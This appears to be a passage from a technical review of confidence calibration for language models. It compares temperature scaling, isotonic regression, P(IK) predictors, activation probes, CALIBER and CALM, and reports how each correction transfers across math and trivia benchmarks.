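The temperature fitted on Alpaca made calibration worse for two models and better for two. The paper concludes that a temperature fitted on one domain does not generalize, but OLMo is a clear exception, because the Alpaca temperature worked about as well for it as the one fitted on matching questions. Both the subject and the format changed in this test, since Alpaca's replies are free text and the test answers were letters. In a quick experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, however, a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed calibration on three evaluations.

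### Moving a correction between math sets and models

Ma and colleagues measured transfer in both directions by fitting corrections to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on GSM8K and on the harder GSMHard, then applying each one unchanged everywhere else. They scored each answer by the average probability of the final answer's tokens. These are the ECE values for isotonic regression.

| Correction fitted on | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard |
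|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.166 | 0.622 | 0.062 | 0.298 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.056 | 0.413 | 0.062 | 0.293 |
| Llama, GSMHard | 0.355 | 0.064 | 0.341 | 0.113 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.150 | 0.019 | 0.264 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | 0.345 | 0.095 | 0.304 | 0.077 |

Each correction worked well on the model and questions it came from. Applying Llama's GSM8K correction to GSMHard lowered ECE by 0.209, but applying its GSMHard correction to GSM8K raised ECE by 0.189.

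The asymmetry follows from the difference in difficulty. Llama's answer tokens had probabilities close to 1 on both sets, but 82% of its answers were right on GSM8K and only 35% on GSMHard. A correction that depends only on the score therefore changes confidence by nearly the same amount on both sets. The correction from GSM8K lowers confidence a little, which helps on GSMHard but leaves most of the error in place. The correction from GSMHard lowers confidence far too much for GSM8K. The problem may be common, because Michael and colleagues found that the 11 models in their study were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A correction from harder tasks would lower scores on the easiest ones, where they are already too low.

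The same model can need very different corrections on different datasets. Platt scaling of Llama's P(True) scores gave $a=0.53$ and $b=0.48$ on GSM8K, and $a=0.57$ and $b=-1.74$ on GSMHard. A raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.84 with the GSM8K values and 0.38 with the GSMHard values.

The largest failure came from applying Qwen's GSM8K correction to Llama, which raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.458, to 0.624. The largest gap in any bin was also 0.624, so nearly all the answers must have landed in a single bin, with a confidence of about 0.20. This probably happened because Qwen's token probabilities are so close to 1 that even a slightly lower value suggests an error, while such values are normal for Llama. On GSMHard, the same correction lowered Llama's ECE from 0.622 to 0.150, but it had again given nearly every answer a confidence of about 0.20, which happened to be closer to the accuracy of 35%.

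Temperature scaling had the same problem. When the temperature fitted for Qwen on GSM8K was used for Llama on the same benchmark, ECE rose by 0.658.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.82 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.74 | 1.79 | 2.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 1.68 | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 3.19 | 3.22 | 3.62 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3.90 | 3.88 | 4.48 |

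Each model's temperatures for GSM8K and SVAMP, two question sets of similar difficulty, differ by at most 0.1. A temperature fitted on one would probably work on the other, although Ma and colleagues did not test this. Temperatures differ far more between model families, so a correction needs refitting whenever the model changes, even if the questions stay the same.

### Training a model to predict its own success

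P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a prediction from the question alone of whether a model will answer correctly. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1. If 20 of them were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They added a small output layer to the model and trained it together with the rest of the network. The loss for a question with $k$ right answers is, on average,

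$$-\frac{k}{30}\log p - \Bigl(1-\frac{k}{30}\Bigr)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when the prediction $p$ equals $k/30$.

The 52-billion-parameter model's predictions were very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions. Kadavath and colleagues then tested the same predictor on other tasks and compared it with one trained on every task in the table except GSM8K. In LAMBADA, the task is to supply the missing last word of a passage. A question counted as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right.

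| Task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, wider training | Brier, trained on TriviaQA | Brier, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The predictor trained on trivia was very good at separating arithmetic questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but it was poorly calibrated on them, with a Brier score more than four times that of the predictor trained on arithmetic. On most new tasks the predictions were too low. On LAMBADA they were low for almost every question, and Kadavath and colleagues call the calibration "terrible".

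GSM8K is the best test of wider training because neither predictor had trained on it. Training on more tasks improved both the ranking and the calibration, but the errors changed direction, from mostly underconfident to overconfident. A developer who had learned from the first predictor to raise its scores on new tasks would have made the second one worse. (The Brier scores for GSM8K look better than they should, since the model failed most of the problems and a low prediction was usually safe.)

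P(IK) also changed sensibly when the prompt included information not seen in training. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of answering correctly. Adding the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%. Hints for GSM8K problems also raised P(IK), and good hints raised it more than misleading ones.

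Such a predictor might only be learning which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) for two models of the same size with different pretraining data, and looked at questions that only one could answer. Each model's predictions were about 6 percentage points higher on questions only it could answer than on questions only the other could answer. Some of what P(IK) measures is therefore specific to the model, but much of it seems to be general difficulty.

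*CALIBER* cites a 2024 study by Kapoor and colleagues among later work that fine-tunes models to estimate their confidence. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer.

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, built a probe from the way a prediction forms across the network's layers. Part of each layer $\ell$ adds a vector $m_\ell$ to a running total $s_\ell$. They measured, for example, whether a layer reinforces the total so far or works against it:

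$$\cos(m_\ell, s_{\ell-1}) = \frac{m_\ell \cdot s_{\ell-1}}{\lVert m_\ell\rVert\,\lVert s_{\ell-1}\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the layer reinforces what came before, and a negative value means that the layer partly cancels it. A logistic regression predicted errors from ten such measures per layer and the probability of the chosen letter.

The tests covered nine instruction-tuned models and five sets of four-option questions. Each score ranked a model's answers from most to least confident, and the comparison used the error rate among the answers kept, averaged as less confident answers were added. This average was lower for the probe than for the letter probability in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3.3-70B on questions about document summaries, it was 10.1% with the probe and 30.3% with the letter probability. For Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU, the probe lowered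 it by only 0.2 percentage points.

Despite the title, this work tests ranking, not calibration. The researchers also trained each probe on 80% of a question set and tested it on the remaining 20%. The gains show that activations contain information about errors that is missing from the letter probabilities, but they don't show that a probe would find it on another kind of question. The work of Haller and colleagues offers some hope, because their probes lost less accuracy than P(True) as the wording of statements became less familiar.

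### Rewards for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for the accuracy of its stated confidence as well as for right answers. CALIBER asks for a confidence before the model reasons and another after it answers. The reward for each response is

$$R = c + F + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{before}}-\hat p)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{after}}-c)^2\bigr]$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $F$ is 1 if the response follows the required format, and $\hat p$ is the share of right answers among all the responses sampled for that question. The squared terms work like a Brier score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average from the last term, and stating 1 earns 0.70.

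The researchers trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 math problems with numerical answers. They compared CALIBER with training that rewarded only correctness and with simplified versions of earlier methods. One of those, RLCR, rewards only a confidence stated after the answer. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC, for the final stated confidence.

| Model | Questions | Correctness only | RLCR | CALIBER |
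|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Math (as in training) | 0.211, 0.502 | 0.092, 0.753 | 0.028, 0.806 |
| 7B | GPQA | 0.609, 0.503 | 0.149, 0.601 | 0.093, 0.585 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 0.317, 0.674 | 0.161, 0.814 | 0.082, 0.809 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 0.789, 0.627 | 0.546, 0.655 | 0.296, 0.669 |
| 30B | Math (as in training) | 0.162, 0.528 | 0.029, 0.807 | 0.022, 0.797 |
| 30B | GPQA | 0.400, 0.503 | 0.130, 0.618 | 0.025, 0.731 |
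| 30B | TriviaQA | 0.418, 0.509 | 0.144, 0.808 | 0.111, 0.857 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 0.942, 0.506 | 0.437, 0.670 | 0.399, 0.673 |

Training on math alone improved calibration on science and trivia questions, which is unusually good transfer. For the larger model, AUROC on TriviaQA also rose from 0.597 to 0.857, so the model got better at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones, in addition to lowering its confidence overall. For the smaller model on GPQA, AUROC barely changed, from 0.584 to 0.585, so the model learned to state lower confidence but became little or no better at making that distinction.

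CALIBER transferred only partly to SimpleQA. After CALIBER, the two models' ECEs were still 0.296 and 0.399, about 10 and 18 times as high as on math. Both models got only about 5% of SimpleQA's questions right, so a constant confidence of 0.05 would have had an ECE near zero.

Another experiment swapped the targets for the two confidences. On math, the smaller model had a slightly lower ECE with the swapped targets (0.024 against 0.028). On the three other question sets, CALIBER's original targets gave both models a lower ECE. For the smaller model on SimpleQA, the ECE was 0.296 with the original targets and 0.529 with the swapped ones. A developer who compared the two versions of the smaller model only on math would have chosen the one that transfers worse.

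*Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a clearer boundary between reasoning tasks and retrieval tasks, which depend on finding or copying information. Training a model's stated confidence on some tasks in either family helped on others in the same family. But confidence training on retrieval tasks did not transfer to reasoning tasks, and made both calibration and accuracy worse. Training the model to separate doubt about its reasoning from doubt about the location of the evidence restored the transfer.

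This is consistent with CALIBER's results, because CALIBER went in the opposite direction, from math to factual questions. TriviaQA and SimpleQA also required the models to remember facts, which may differ from finding them in a supplied text. Together the two papers suggest that a developer who can train on only one kind of task should choose reasoning, but no experiment has compared both directions with the same models and rewards.

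### Changing the training loss

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* proposes a method called CALM, which builds something like a temperature into fine-tuning. Each token $k$ in the vocabulary gets its own temperature $\tau_k$ and its own shift $l_k$:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau_k + l_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau_j + l_j)}$$

The program alternates between training the model on reference answers with log loss and adjusting the temperatures and shifts to increase the entropy of the model's predictions on other questions, without using their answers. The training on reference answers keeps the entropy from rising so far that the model stops answering well.

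CALM trained on Alpaca had an ECE on the multiple-choice test of 0.105 for Llama, 0.038 for Vicuna, 0.088 for OLMo and 0.082 for Mistral. These were lower than the ECEs with a temperature fitted on Alpaca for every model except OLMo. But Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, a large loss in exchange for better calibration, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between training runs. When matching questions were available, ordinary temperature scaling worked much better than CALM. Its ECE for Llama was 0.022, compared with 0.175 for CALM trained on the same kind of questions.

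On open-ended questions, the researchers trained on PopQA, tested on TriviaQA and measured meaning-level confidence. Average ECE over the four models fell from 0.085 to 0.067. Mistral improved most, from 0.074 to 0.037, and OLMo didn't improve. This comparison didn't include temperature scaling.

Raising entropy can only correct overconfidence. It suits chat models, which are usually overconfident, but would make an underconfident model more underconfident. The entropy step doesn't need answers marked right or wrong, but the researchers chose each method's settings by the lowest ECE, which does.

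Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observe that calibration often gets worse late in training. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Their method saves the early model and penalizes the final model for moving away from the early model's predictions. Choosing which early model to save requires a marked validation set, so the choice may depend on the questions in that set.

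### What each method requires

| Method | Marked answers | Access to the model | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Often about 50 | Logits or probabilities of options or tokens | No |
| Platt scaling, isotonic regression | Often about 50 | Any numerical score | No |
| P(IK) | 30 for each of many questions | Weights | Yes |
| Activation probe | Thousands in the study by Eusebi and colleagues | Activations | Only the probe |
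| CALIBER | Many sampled answers to 30,000 problems | Weights | Yes |
| CALM | A set of questions with reference answers | Weights | Yes |

When a commercial model's service returns only text, users can still apply Platt scaling or isotonic regression to the model's stated confidences. The result will be rough because those confidences take few distinct values.

The figure of 50 comes from Ma and colleagues, who found that 50 marked answers were enough to improve Llama-3.1-8B's calibration substantially on all three math sets. Fewer were enough on GSMHard, because overconfidence is visible only in wrong answers. If a model is right 96% of the time, only about two of 50 random answers are wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest including extra wrong answers when labels are scarce. Anyone who does this also has to give those answers less weight, or the corrected confidences will be too low.

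A correction can make calibration worse even when it is fitted on marked answers to the same kind of question. On GSM8K, isotonic regression fitted this way raised the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B's P(True) from 0.055 to 0.076.

### Options without marked answers from the new questions

Some changes to the score need no marked answers. Jiang and colleagues translated each answer option into German and back to get several paraphrases, then added up their probabilities. This lowered ECE from 0.057 to 0.051 on their ordinary test sets and from 0.144 to 0.122 on MMLU. It helped mainly on short questions, and using more than ten paraphrases added little. Adding the opening sentences of a relevant Wikipedia article to the prompt lowered ECE to 0.051 on the ordinary sets and 0.130 on MMLU, but accuracy on the ordinary sets fell from 76.9% to 74.4%.

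When an answer includes written reasoning, a user can average the token probabilities over the whole response or over the final answer alone. Averaging over the whole response gave a lower ECE in every test by Ma and colleagues. But after isotonic regression, the two averages had almost the same ECE for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K (0.054 and 0.056), so the choice affects calibration most when there are no marked answers to fit a correction.

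A user can also apply a correction fitted on other questions, preferably for the same model, in the same format and at a similar difficulty. The close match between the temperatures for GSM8K and SVAMP suggests that this can work. Difficulty is hard to judge, though, because questions that look alike to a person may not be equally hard for the model. If the model is overconfident on the new questions, a correction from easier ones will usually remove only part of the overconfidence, while one from harder questions may overcorrect, as it did for Llama on GSM8K.

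No method can confirm from the scores alone that the borrowed correction is right. Two sets of questions could produce identical scores, with 80% of the answers right in one and 40% in the other, and any mapping of those scores would give both sets the same confidence. Marking even a few answers from the new set can reveal an error that large. With 50 randomly chosen answers marked, the measured accuracy will usually be within about 14 percentage points of the true value. That is precise enough to detect a model that is 97% confident and 35% accurate, but not to tell whether a confidence of 80% should have been 75%.
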